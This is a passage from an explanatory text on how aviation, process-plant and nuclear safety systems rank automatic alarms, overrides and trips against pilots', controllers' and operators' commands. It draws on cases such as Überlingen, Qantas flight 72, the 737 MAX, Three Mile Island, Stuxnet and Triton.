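One reason is that TCAS has more recent and more precise data. According to Law, TCAS updates every second and radar every 4 to 10 seconds. TCAS can also read altitude in steps of 25 feet. The controller's screen shows it in steps of 100 feet, and may lag by as much as 500 feet when an aircraft is climbing or descending. At Überlingen the radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. When the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, the Boeing had already descended to about 35,600 feet.

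The alarm has better data about the two aircraft, but the controller knows where other traffic is going and what clearances it has. Law describes a case in which an ATR 72 followed its "descend" advisory while a Boeing 737 descended toward it on the controller's orders. The ATR's alarm then instructed the crew to descend more steeply, which brought them into a new conflict with a third aircraft 2,000 feet below the ATR's original level. But the ATR had to go that low only because the 737's crew had ignored their own "climb" advisory. Law calculates that if both crews had complied, each aircraft would have moved about 300 feet.

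The stronger reason is coordination. An advisory to climb is safe partly because the other crew is probably being told to descend, so a pilot who descends instead is likely to meet them. EUROCONTROL's simulations of the Überlingen collision showed that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had ignored TCAS, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below. Similarly, the 747's captain at Yaizu would have been right to descend if the DC-10 had stayed level. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the Überlingen aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller.

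Law's other cases fit this explanation. In two, only one crew followed the advisory, and the aircraft passed 100 feet apart vertically. In a third, both crews followed their advisories against the controllers' instructions and passed 1,020 feet apart. Law chose these cases to persuade pilots, so they illustrate how the failure happens but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Coordination requires a single rule, and that rule favors the alarm mainly because the controller may not know what advisories the crews have received. A controller must notice a conflict, devise a solution and radio it to the right crew on a shared channel. At Yaizu, the order went to the wrong aircraft. TCAS sends matched advisories to both cockpits at nearly the same moment, but it does not necessarily inform the controller. The DC-10's crew reported their advisory ten seconds after the aircraft had passed.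 At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, while another pilot was calling the controller on a different frequency. Until such a report arrives, a controller can keep issuing orders that make the danger worse. The BFU recommended that aircraft send advisories to the ground automatically, which would shorten this gap, though people would still need time to react.

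### Exceptions and compliance

Under ICAO's procedures, warnings of a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS. This order makes sense because avoiding another aircraft doesn't help if the crew hits the ground in the process. According to the Tupolev's manual, TCAS also stops issuing resolution advisories near the ground, below 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb.

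A pilot who cannot fully comply with an advisory should still avoid the opposite maneuver. Law describes two cases in which a Boeing 737 received a "climb" advisory at its maximum certified altitude. One crew climbed only about 100 feet, which still increased the separation. The other crew decided they could not climb and descended instead, toward an aircraft that was following its own advisory to descend.

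Seeing the other aircraft used to be an accepted reason to disregard an advisory. The ACAS II Bulletin now tells pilots to comply even if they think they can see it. At high altitude, a pilot can rarely judge another aircraft's height or path by eye until it is very close, and may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

Pilots have not always complied. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), Kuchar and Drumm used radar data from the Boston area to check how pilots responded to "climb" advisories. Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. Kuchar and Drumm believed that some in the last group had seen the other aircraft and decided they did not need to climb. The figures are old and come from one region, but they show that ICAO's amendment alone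 did not make every pilot comply.

Engineers have therefore made TCAS better at handling a crew that disobeys it. The version in use at Überlingen could reverse the Boeing's advisory from descend to climb once the Tupolev was clearly descending, but only if the aircraft had already crossed in altitude and were more than 100 feet apart vertically. These two were descending at almost the same altitude. EUROCONTROL found that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the advisory, giving enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The current version, 7.1, can reverse advisories in such cases.

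### When the alarm is false

The rule has no exception for an alarm that the pilot only suspects is false, and five seconds is too short to check. A false advisory therefore makes the pilot override a correct command from the controller. The harm is usually limited. Thirty seconds at 1,500 feet per minute moves an aircraft 750 feet, which uses up most of the usual 1,000-foot vertical separation but does not by itself cause a collision. If the maneuver brings the aircraft close to real traffic, TCAS should detect that traffic too.

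Several crews approaching Washington National Airport on March 1, 2025, received collision alerts when no other aircraft was near. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz said the cause was counter-drone testing by the Secret Service and the Navy on a radio band close to the one TCAS uses. This interference from friendly agencies triggered false alerts on several aircraft in succession, whereas TCAS normally fails independently on each aircraft.

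A deliberate attack could do the same. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on two weaknesses in TCAS. An attacker could use one to make nonexistent aircraft appear and trigger resolution advisories, and the other to switch the advisories off. CISA said researchers had demonstrated both in a laboratory but that an attack outside the lab was unlikely, and it knew of no fix for the first. The second matters as much for the precedence rule, because a crew that receives no advisory has only the controller's command to follow.

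False terrain warnings are a harder problem because they outrank both TCAS and the controller. The warning system compares the aircraft's position, often taken from satellite navigation, with a stored map of the ground. If interference shifts the reported position, the system may issue a "pull up" warning over flat land or open sea. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's bulletin on satellite-navigation interference lists such warnings among the known effects. TCAS measures distance directly from transponder replies, so this interference does not ordinarily set it off.

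A crew cruising at 36,000 feet can recognize a terrain warning as false, but a crew descending among mountains at night must pull up because the warning could be real. Pilots who have heard many false warnings on one route may hesitate at a real one. Their doubt would be reasonable, but they should still obey wherever high ground is possible, because an unnecessary climb is far less harmful than hitting a mountain.

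### ACAS X

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses advisories differently. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the method. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers instead specify how aircraft are likely to move and assign penalties to collisions, unnecessary alarms and reversals. A computer then works backward from the moment of closest approach and stores the expected penalty for each advisory in a table. In flight, the system estimates where both aircraft are, allows for uncertainty in that estimate, and selects the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. Researchers have formally verified parts of this logic.

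Neither TCAS nor ACAS X receives the controller's instruction as an input, whereas the truck in the freight yard used the operator's "clear" as one piece of evidence. ACAS X should reduce conflicts between advisories and controllers' instructions by producing fewer unnecessary alarms, but when the two do conflict, the crew must still follow the advisory.

ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, can also advise turns, and it coordinates with TCAS on other aircraft. The drone's pilot is on the ground, and the radio link may be slow or fail, so the five seconds that TCAS allows for a human response may pass before the pilot receives the advisory. The system can therefore carry out the maneuver automatically.

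## When may flight software act against the pilot?

On most airliners, TCAS leaves the maneuver to the pilot, but other flight software moves the control surfaces itself, sometimes opposite to the pilot's input. That input is a command, and the software overrides it based on sensor readings. A correct override can prevent a crash, but the pilot may have only seconds to recover from a false one.

### Hard and soft limits

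An airliner flies safely only within certain ranges of speed, pitch, bank and load, which engineers call its flight envelope. *Flight envelope protection* is software that keeps the aircraft inside those ranges. Much of it depends on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Lowering the nose reduces this angle, so software that prevents stalls must be able to push the nose down while the pilot is pulling it up.

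*In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes how the Airbus A330 does this. The pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft up or down. The stick has no mechanical link to the elevators. Under what Airbus calls "normal law", the computers keep the aircraft within the envelope however far the pilot moves the stick. This is a *hard limit*. The software can lose this power to override the pilot when equipment fails. After certain failures the system changes to "alternate law", which drops some of the protections, and after further failures to "direct law", which drops them all.

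A *soft limit* resists the pilot, who can override it with enough force. On Boeing's 777 and 787, for example, the controls become heavier near the edge of the flight envelope. A hard limit lets a pilot who needs to climb at once pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. However, the pilot cannot override it when the sensors are wrong, or when there is a reason to exceed the envelope that the designers did not foresee, such as a mountain ahead. A hard limit therefore needs more reliable sensors than a soft one.

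### Qantas flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an A330 with 315 people aboard was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. It had three units that independently measured airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. One of them began sending short bursts of wrong values labeled as valid data. Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but for about 1.8 seconds this had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft descended 690 feet, and most people who were not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

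The computers compared the three units and, for most measurements, used the middle value, which a single bad unit cannot shift far. Angle of attack was an exception because two of the three sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slid sideways, both could be wrong by a similar amount, and the middle value would then be wrong too, even if the left sensor was correct. To avoid this common-cause failure, Airbus used the average of the left sensor and one right sensor, and kept the third as a check.

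If either of the two averaged readings differed too much from the middle value, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If a unit disagreed for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight. A single short spike therefore had no effect. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next pair of readings without checking them against the third. On flight 72, the first spike started the 1.2-second period but was too short for the computers to reject the unit, and a second spike was present when the period ended. The bad unit then gave 50.6° and the good one 2.3°, which averaged about 26°. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators 10° nose-down.

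An A330 normally cruises at an angle of attack of 2° or 3°, so a reading of 50° was implausible. The ATSB notes that a range check on the readings, or a comparison with the aircraft's pitch, could have prevented the accident. But it adds that this is clear only in hindsight, because nobody had seen a unit produce repeated spikes. Airbus had rewritten this part of the software after flight tests exposed a problem with the first version, and the rewrite introduced the flaw. Investigators never found what triggered the spikes.

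Other restrictions on the software limited the harm. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if a high reading lasted two seconds, and the computers would have rejected a unit whose readings differed from the others for that long. A second mechanism, which supplied 6° of the 10°, worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps up. The same spikes therefore could not have pushed the nose down just before landing. After the second pitch-down, the computers had recorded enough faults in themselves to switch to alternate law, which removed the stall protection.

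The crew could have prevented both pitch-downs by switching off part of the faulty unit, but none of the many cockpit warnings included that instruction. When another A330 had the same fault that December, its crew followed a new Airbus procedure and switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second period and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate.

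### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The software in the two 737 MAX crashes had a more modest purpose than the A330's stall protection. According to FAA (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, the MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, and in some tight turns, the engines made the control column lighter to pull than regulations allow, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). At a high angle of attack, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder. It works only when the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up.

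The original MCAS acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer up to 2.5° over about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it and move the stabilizer back with a trim switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each activation started from the stabilizer's current position, so the movements could add up until the pilot could no longer hold the nose up with the column.

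Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor, and its reading differed from the other sensor's by about 21°. MCAS did not compare the two readings. The cockpit display could warn of such a disagreement only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

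The pilots could stop MCAS for good with a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight used them and landed safely. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew could handle the fault with existing procedures. After the first crash, it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came four months later.

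Boeing had assumed crews would deal with an MCAS malfunction correctly within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The Indonesian findings quoted by AirInsight, an aviation news site, help explain why the Lion Air pilots took longer. They reacted to the growing force on the column, first by pulling against it. Their manuals did not mention MCAS, and the bad sensor had also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment had never included the full 2.5° of movement. The previous crew had shown that the override could work, but their success was weak evidence that most crews would find it in time.

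### What the FAA required before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and cleared it to return in November 2020. Each of the main software changes addresses a different failure.

| Required change | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time | One sensor giving a false reading |
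| MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the trim switch no longer resets it | Repeated activation against the pilot |
| MCAS shuts down if the stabilizer moves too far from its position at the first activation | A total movement that the pilot cannot counter with the column |
| Each of the two flight control computers checks the other's stabilizer commands and can block them | A computer fault, even when the sensors are right |
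| The sensor-disagreement alert works on every aircraft | Pilots not knowing that a sensor is wrong |

The FAA also required new checklists, pilot training and rerouted wiring. Its stated aim was that after a stabilizer failure, "safe flight is not dependent on the timeliness" of the crew's response. The FAA thereby dropped the assumption that pilots will diagnose the fault in a few seconds.

With only two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is wrong. Shutting MCAS down is acceptable on the MAX because the aircraft can fly without it. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's behavior in a stall with and without MCAS. The A330 has a third sensor because its protections need the angle of attack throughout the flight. The 5.5° threshold is a compromise because it has to allow for normal differences between the two sides of the fuselage. The 21° error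 on the Lion Air aircraft would have exceeded it easily.

The sensor comparison does not cover every failure. If the aircraft detects a fault in one sensor's wiring, MCAS continues to operate on the other sensor alone. Two sensors that were wrong by the same amount would pass the comparison. In either case, the restriction to a single activation and the limit on total movement still protect the pilot. Boeing says the pilot can counteract movement up to that limit with the control column. The FAA expects the other changes to stop MCAS before it reaches the limit.

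### When the computer is wrong

Comparing sensors does not help if the error arises inside the computer. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising near Tampa, Florida, pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau based on preliminary US data, reports that this happened during a probable switch between two of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, which control pitch and roll. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), a law firm article, reports 15 injuries, while AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports 22.

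On November 28 Airbus ordered urgent fixes to about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family aircraft in service. In an alert quoted by AeroInside, Airbus told airlines that one version of the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104, and that they should replace L104 with L103+. Clyde & Co reports that intense solar radiation may have corrupted data critical to the flight controls. None of these accounts mentions a faulty sensor. The cause is still only probable, but Airbus had good reason not to wait for certainty, because the aircraft were all running the same software and a solar flare could affect many of them on the same day.

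The defense against corrupted computation is to do the calculation twice. Each of the A330's main flight control computers does this in two separate channels and compares the results. This can catch a damaged chip, but it did not prevent the first pitch-down on Qantas flight 72. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the second spike. The redesigned MAX checks both its sensors and its computers, which is necessary because neither check can replace the other.

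The Qantas and JetBlue events may also share a weakness in how the aircraft handled transitions. The A330's computers went wrong as they returned from a stored value to live readings, and the A320 probably pitched down as one computer took over from another. Backup arrangements add such transitions, and engineers can easily overlook them. The ATSB recommended that designers examine the effect of different inputs in every mode of operation, especially during changes between modes.

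### Auto GCAS

A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn and be unable to respond to a warning. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), fitted to the F-16, therefore takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, published by the Dutch aerospace research center NLR, lists other crashes that the system could reduce, including those caused by disorientation and loss of awareness.

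Auto GCAS has three requirements, in strict order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid hitting the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* says the system does nothing if it cannot establish that the danger is real or that acting would make the aircraft safer. Avoiding the ground ranks last because needless pull-ups may distract or disorient pilots, or lead them to switch the system off and lose its protection. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft.

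Auto GCAS's designers accept that it will miss some real emergencies, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and an unexpected pull-up can itself be dangerous. By contrast, the freight-yard truck stopped at the slightest risk because a needless stop did little harm.

The system avoids most false overrides by acting late. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery, compares it with a stored terrain map, and acts only when the path comes too close to the ground. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* puts the safety margin at only a couple of hundred feet, which has to cover map errors and system delays. Few pilots would deliberately delay a recovery that long, so the pilot's failure to pull up by then is evidence that something is wrong. The system also checks itself for errors before it acts.

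The recovery goes ahead unless the pilot overrides it, so it still happens when the pilot is unconscious. The remaining risk is that a disoriented pilot cancels a recovery that was needed.

The FAA VAIL Project credits the F-16 system with many documented saves and reports no accident since the system's introduction in which a pilot flew a controllable F-16 into the ground. The absence of such crashes is better evidence than the number of saves, because counting saves requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done.

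NLR reports that engineers see no reason similar technology could not work on airliners. But the satellite-navigation interference that causes false terrain warnings could also make an automatic system pull up when no high ground is near. An airliner version would need an independent check on position, such as a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly.

### How much authority to give the software

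Designers can vary how many sensor sources must agree before the software acts, how far it can move the controls, how long it can keep acting, and how easily the pilot can stop it. Whether the software uses all its sources every time it acts matters more than how many it has. Qantas flight 72 had three sources and still pitched down, so adding sources, the obvious remedy for MCAS, may not be enough on its own.

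How long the software acts can matter more than whether the pilot can resist it. The Qantas captain had no control over the pitch for nearly two seconds, but the aircraft responded normally as soon as the false value faded. The MAX pilots could interrupt each activation of MCAS, but it activated again each time they released the switch. An override that lasts only while the pilot holds a switch is weak if the cause of the problem persists.

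A limit on total movement applies whatever the cause, so it covers faults that nobody anticipated as well as the bad sensors and computers that comparisons catch. But it restricts the software just as much when the software is right. This is acceptable for MCAS, which only has to adjust the feel of the column, but it would defeat the purpose of Auto GCAS, which may need to pull up as hard as the aircraft can. Auto GCAS has to rely instead on acting late, checking itself and letting the pilot cancel.

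An override is easiest to use when it responds to the pilot's natural reaction. On the redesigned MAX, pulling the column is always enough to keep the aircraft level. The cutout switches are harder to use because the pilot must first work out that the stabilizer is the problem. They also disconnect the electric trim, so the pilot has to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which takes more force at high speed. The FAA made Boeing measure these forces and test whether pilots could apply them.

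But a frightened pilot may react wrongly by pulling back in a real stall, which makes it worse, and a soft limit lets the pilot do so. Hard limits are justified where the sensors are more reliable than a pilot under stress. The ATSB found only one flight in over 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours on which false data from one of these units had pushed the nose down. This suggests false overrides are very rare, but a full comparison would also need the number of stalls the limits prevented, which is much harder to count.

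## How do industrial plants rank operators, automatic trips and instruments?

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a chemical plant can usually stop, so process plants let an automatic shutdown override both the operator and the ordinary controls. This works only if the shutdown system does not share the faults of whatever it overrides, and much of the engineering therefore goes into keeping it separate.

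### The layers of a process plant

Suppose a pump is filling a storage tank with gasoline. The ordinary control system reads a level gauge and adjusts the inlet valve to keep the tank about 70% full. If the level passes 85%, an alarm sounds and the operator can close the valve or stop the pump. If it reaches 95%, a separate *safety instrumented system* shuts a second valve, whatever the operator or the control system has ordered. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a *trip*. A wall around the tank, which works without sensors or commands, contains any gasoline that still overflows.

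These layers can fail together. If the gauge sticks at 60%, the control system keeps filling the tank. The alarm stays silent because it uses the same gauge, and the operator sees a normal level on the screen. Only the safety system can then prevent an overflow, and it needs its own level sensor to do so.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires the control and safety systems to be separate enough that a fault in the control system cannot disable the safety system. Plants usually achieve this with separate sensors, computers and valves. This layout largely determines whether a trip overrides a command. For example, a tank may have two valves in series on its fill pipe, one for each system. The control system can open only its own valve, so a command to keep filling has no effect after a trip closes the other.

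The standard normally requires the process to stay in its safe state until someone resets it. It also normally requires a manual trip, such as an emergency button, that works without the safety computer. The operator can therefore stop the process even when the sensors detect no danger, but cannot keep it running when the sensors detect danger. The truck in the freight yard followed the same rule, because either the sensor or the operator could stop it.

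IEC 61511 also grades safety functions by how often they may fail when the plant needs them. A function at safety integrity level 1 may fail in 1% to 10% of those cases, level 2 in 0.1% to 1%, and level 3 in 0.01% to 0.1%. Engineers choose a level by estimating how often the hazard will arise and how much of the risk the other layers remove. They may assume that the ordinary control system reduces the risk by at most a factor of ten, unless they build it to the standard too.

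### Bypasses

Plants have *bypasses*, which make the safety system temporarily ignore a sensor or take no action on its reading. Technicians need them to test and replace sensors while the plant is running. Some trips also have to be off during startup. For example, a trip that stops a pump when the flow is low would prevent the pump from ever starting.

A bypass is a permissive command because it lifts a protection. It also reverses the ranking by letting a person's judgment that the plant is safe override a sensor. IEC 61511 therefore requires plants to restrict who can set a bypass, make it visible to operators, limit how long it lasts and provide other protection in the meantime. For example, a worker with a radio might watch the tank's level while a technician replaces the sensor.

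The time limit matters because a bypass can outlast the reason for it. When the technician sets it, someone is at the tank and knows the sensor is out of service. Two shifts later, the operators may assume the trip is working. Needless trips increase this risk because they halt production, which gives staff a reason to leave a troublesome sensor bypassed.

### Priority logic in nuclear plants

In a nuclear plant, several systems may send commands to the same valve or pump. For example, an operator's workstation may command a valve to close while a safety computer commands it to open. A *priority module* receives all these commands and passes on the one with the highest rank. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2009), interim guidance also known as DI&C-ISG-04, explains how US regulators expected such modules to work.

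The main rule is that a safety command to put equipment in its safe state overrides all others. A command that only cancels a safe-state command ranks lower, even if it comes from a safety system. Otherwise, a software fault could make the main safety system send a false cancel command and block a backup system from protecting the plant.

The general preference for restrictive commands gives no answer when the equipment has no single safe state. The guidance gives the example of an isolation valve on a pipe that carries emergency cooling water into the reactor's containment building. The valve must be open in some accidents and closed in others. Engineers then have to rank the commands by studying the plant, explain their reasoning and have specialists review it.

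Plants also divide their safety equipment into duplicate groups called divisions, each with its own sensors and computers. The guidance protects each division from commands that originate outside it:

| Command from outside the division | What the guidance allows |
|---|---|
| Operate safety equipment | Only through the priority module, and never while the equipment is performing its safety function |
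| Bypass a safety function | Only if the division itself has determined that this is acceptable |
| Reset a safety command | Only if the division can establish by itself that the safety function has done its job |
| Suppress a safety function | Never |

If the decision to reset depends on an operator's judgment, the guidance prohibits a reset from outside the division, because the equipment would have no protection against a wrong or accidental reset. The operator has to use the division's own controls.

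Workstations must also require two actions for each command, such as a click and a confirmation. The guidance describes this as protection against spurious commands rather than operator error. An operator who misunderstands the situation will probably confirm the command anyway.

The priority module can itself fail, so the guidance recommends testing every possible combination of inputs. A module with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 combinations, which is easy to test, but one with 30 has more than a billion. If the module's response also depends on earlier inputs, designers must test every sequence too, or justify leaving some out. This favors very simple modules. The guidance also advises against comparing sensors from different divisions inside the safety system. The comparison could expose a faulty sensor, but it adds complexity and lets one division influence another.

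The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls* lists the 2009 document as closed and incorporated into a regulatory guide. That guide, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), endorses most of an industry standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2-2016, and compliance is voluntary. According to the guide's 2022 draft, the standard covers how to rank safety and non-safety commands but does not specify whether a separate device must do the ranking. The draft calls for plants to analyze any new hazards created by connecting safety and non-safety systems.

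### Three Mile Island

A priority module determines which command reaches a valve, but the valve may still not move, as happened on March 28, 1979, at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

Just after 4:00 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the reactor's coolant, so the coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some coolant out. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. The valve and the shutdown had both worked as designed. Five seconds later, the pressure had dropped enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open.

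A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, but according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, it showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light could not have revealed that fault, because the signal is the same whether or not the valve closes.

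Cooling water escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its cooling water, through the valve and a drain line. Although the reactor had shut down, its radioactive material was still producing heat, at first about 6% as much as at full power.

An automatic safety system responded correctly by pumping in about 1,000 gallons of water per minute. The operators cut this to less than 100 because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure and normally holds both water and steam. They had been trained to keep it from filling completely. But the open valve was at the top of this tank, so water was surging up into it while steam formed elsewhere in the system. The gauge showed the pressurizer's level correctly, but the operators wrongly took it to mean that the reactor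 had enough water.

Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods. The commission estimated that the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It also found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the automatic flow.

Other instruments contradicted the light. BTW Media, an online news outlet, lists an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling pressure in the cooling system. But operators had to weigh these signs against a light that seemed to settle the question. More than 100 alarms also went off early in the accident, and the printer that logged them fell over an hour and a half behind.

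A rule against reducing the water flow while the pressure was falling might have helped more than another alarm. It would also have been right in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. There too, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the automatic water supply. The consequences were minor because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer and at a power company, and an official at the nuclear regulator, all identified the danger before 1979, but no warning reached the plants.

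The simplest remedy is to measure the result of a command. A switch on the valve stem can show the valve's position, and a flow meter in the drain pipe can show whether water is still escaping. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal is "not an adequate proxy". The flow meter is the better check because a damaged valve can leak even when closed.

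Three Mile Island is also evidence against a general rule that people should be able to override automatic protection. But the 2009 guidance might not have prevented the accident, because it restricts commands from outside a safety division, and operators still need controls inside the division to adjust the flow of water.

### How sensors vote

An automatic trip should rank high only if its sensors are reliable. A single sensor may miss a real hazard and let the plant keep running as ordered (a missed override), or it may trip the plant when there is no hazard (a false override). Many plants therefore install two or three sensors for the same hazard and combine their outputs by voting.

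Let *p* be the chance that a sensor fails to detect a real hazard, and suppose sensors fail independently. In a *one-out-of-two* arrangement, either of two sensors alone can trip the plant. The trip fails only if both miss the hazard, which has probability p².

In a *two-out-of-two* arrangement, both sensors must detect the hazard. The trip works only if neither fails, which has probability (1 − p)². The chance of failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², or about 2p when p is small.

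In a *two-out-of-three* arrangement, the trip fails if at least two of the three sensors fail. Exactly two can fail in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The probability that the trip fails is therefore 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For needless trips, let *q* be the chance that a sensor is falsely signaling danger at a given moment. One-out-of-two now does badly, because either sensor can cause a needless trip, with probability 2q − q². Two-out-of-two does well, at q², because both sensors must be wrong. Two-out-of-three needs two false signals, so its chance is 3q² − 2q³. If p and q are both 1%, the results are:

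| Arrangement | Fails to trip | Trips needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-out-of-two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by nearly doubling the other. A third sensor reduces both by a factor of more than 30, which helps explain why two-out-of-three voting is so common. For a simple limit, such as a tank level of 95%, this voting gives the same result as using the middle of the three readings, as the A330 did for most of its measurements.

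These figures change when a technician bypasses one of the three sensors, taking it out of service. The designer must decide in advance how the other two will vote. If either can trip the plant, the chance of a missed hazard is 0.01%. If both must agree, it is 1.99%, worse than with a single sensor. Requiring agreement avoids needless trips during maintenance, but leaves the plant least protected while people are working on it.

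### When sensors fail together

The formulas assume that sensors fail independently, but one technician may miscalibrate all three. If 10% of each sensor's failures are common-cause failures, which disable all three sensors at once, then its 1% chance of failure consists of a 0.1% chance of a shared failure and a 0.9% chance of an independent one.

Voting does not reduce the shared part. For one-out-of-two, the chance of failing to trip is about 0.1% + (0.9%)², or 0.108%, which is 11 times the original estimate. The shared part accounts for more than 90% of that 0.108%. For two-out-of-three, the chance rises from 0.03% to about 0.124%, and the shared part accounts for about 80% of the new figure. A third sensor in a one-out-of-three arrangement would reduce the independent part to almost nothing, but the total would still be 0.1%.

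Counting the shared failures can lower the safety level a plant may claim under IEC 61511. If each sensor fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, two-out-of-three voting falls within level 3. With the shared failures included, it reaches only level 2, before counting any failures of the computer or the valve.

The 10% figure is usually the least certain part of the calculation, because shared failures are so rare that a single plant may never record one. Engineers have to estimate it from industry data and checklists. They can reduce the shared fraction by using sensors that work on different principles, such as a float and a radar gauge, and by having different people calibrate them on different days. If it fell from 10% to 2%, the one-out-of-two arrangement would fail about 0.03% of the time, which is a much larger improvement than adding sensors of the same kind could provide.

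The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), would require safety system designs to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The 1991 version of the standard, which existing regulations use, has no such clause. Under the proposal, plants could choose their own method and use estimates of likelihood and consequences to justify it.

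### Stuxnet and Triton

An attacker can cause a common-cause failure on purpose, so a percentage from maintenance records is a poor measure of the risk. Two attacks on industrial plants each undermined a different assumption about independence.

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the commands that controlled their speed while showing the operators readings from normal operation. The operators were meant to be a separate layer of protection who could stop the process if the controls misbehaved. They could not provide an independent check because they saw the process through the same control system that the attackers had corrupted. The freight-yard operator who watches the truck's own camera has the same problem.

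The Triton malware, discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the plant's safety instrumented system. It let the attackers change what the safety controllers did, so they could have made the highest-ranking layer ignore a real hazard or trip the plant whenever they chose. Voting between sensors does not protect against such an attack, because the attackers can alter the program that counts the votes.

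The plant escaped serious harm partly because the controllers were built to fail safely. Each had redundant processors that checked one another, and the controllers shut the process down when a check failed. The shutdown led investigators to the attack. The attackers apparently triggered it by mistake, so it shows the value of a safe state but is weak evidence that the same defense would stop a more careful attempt.

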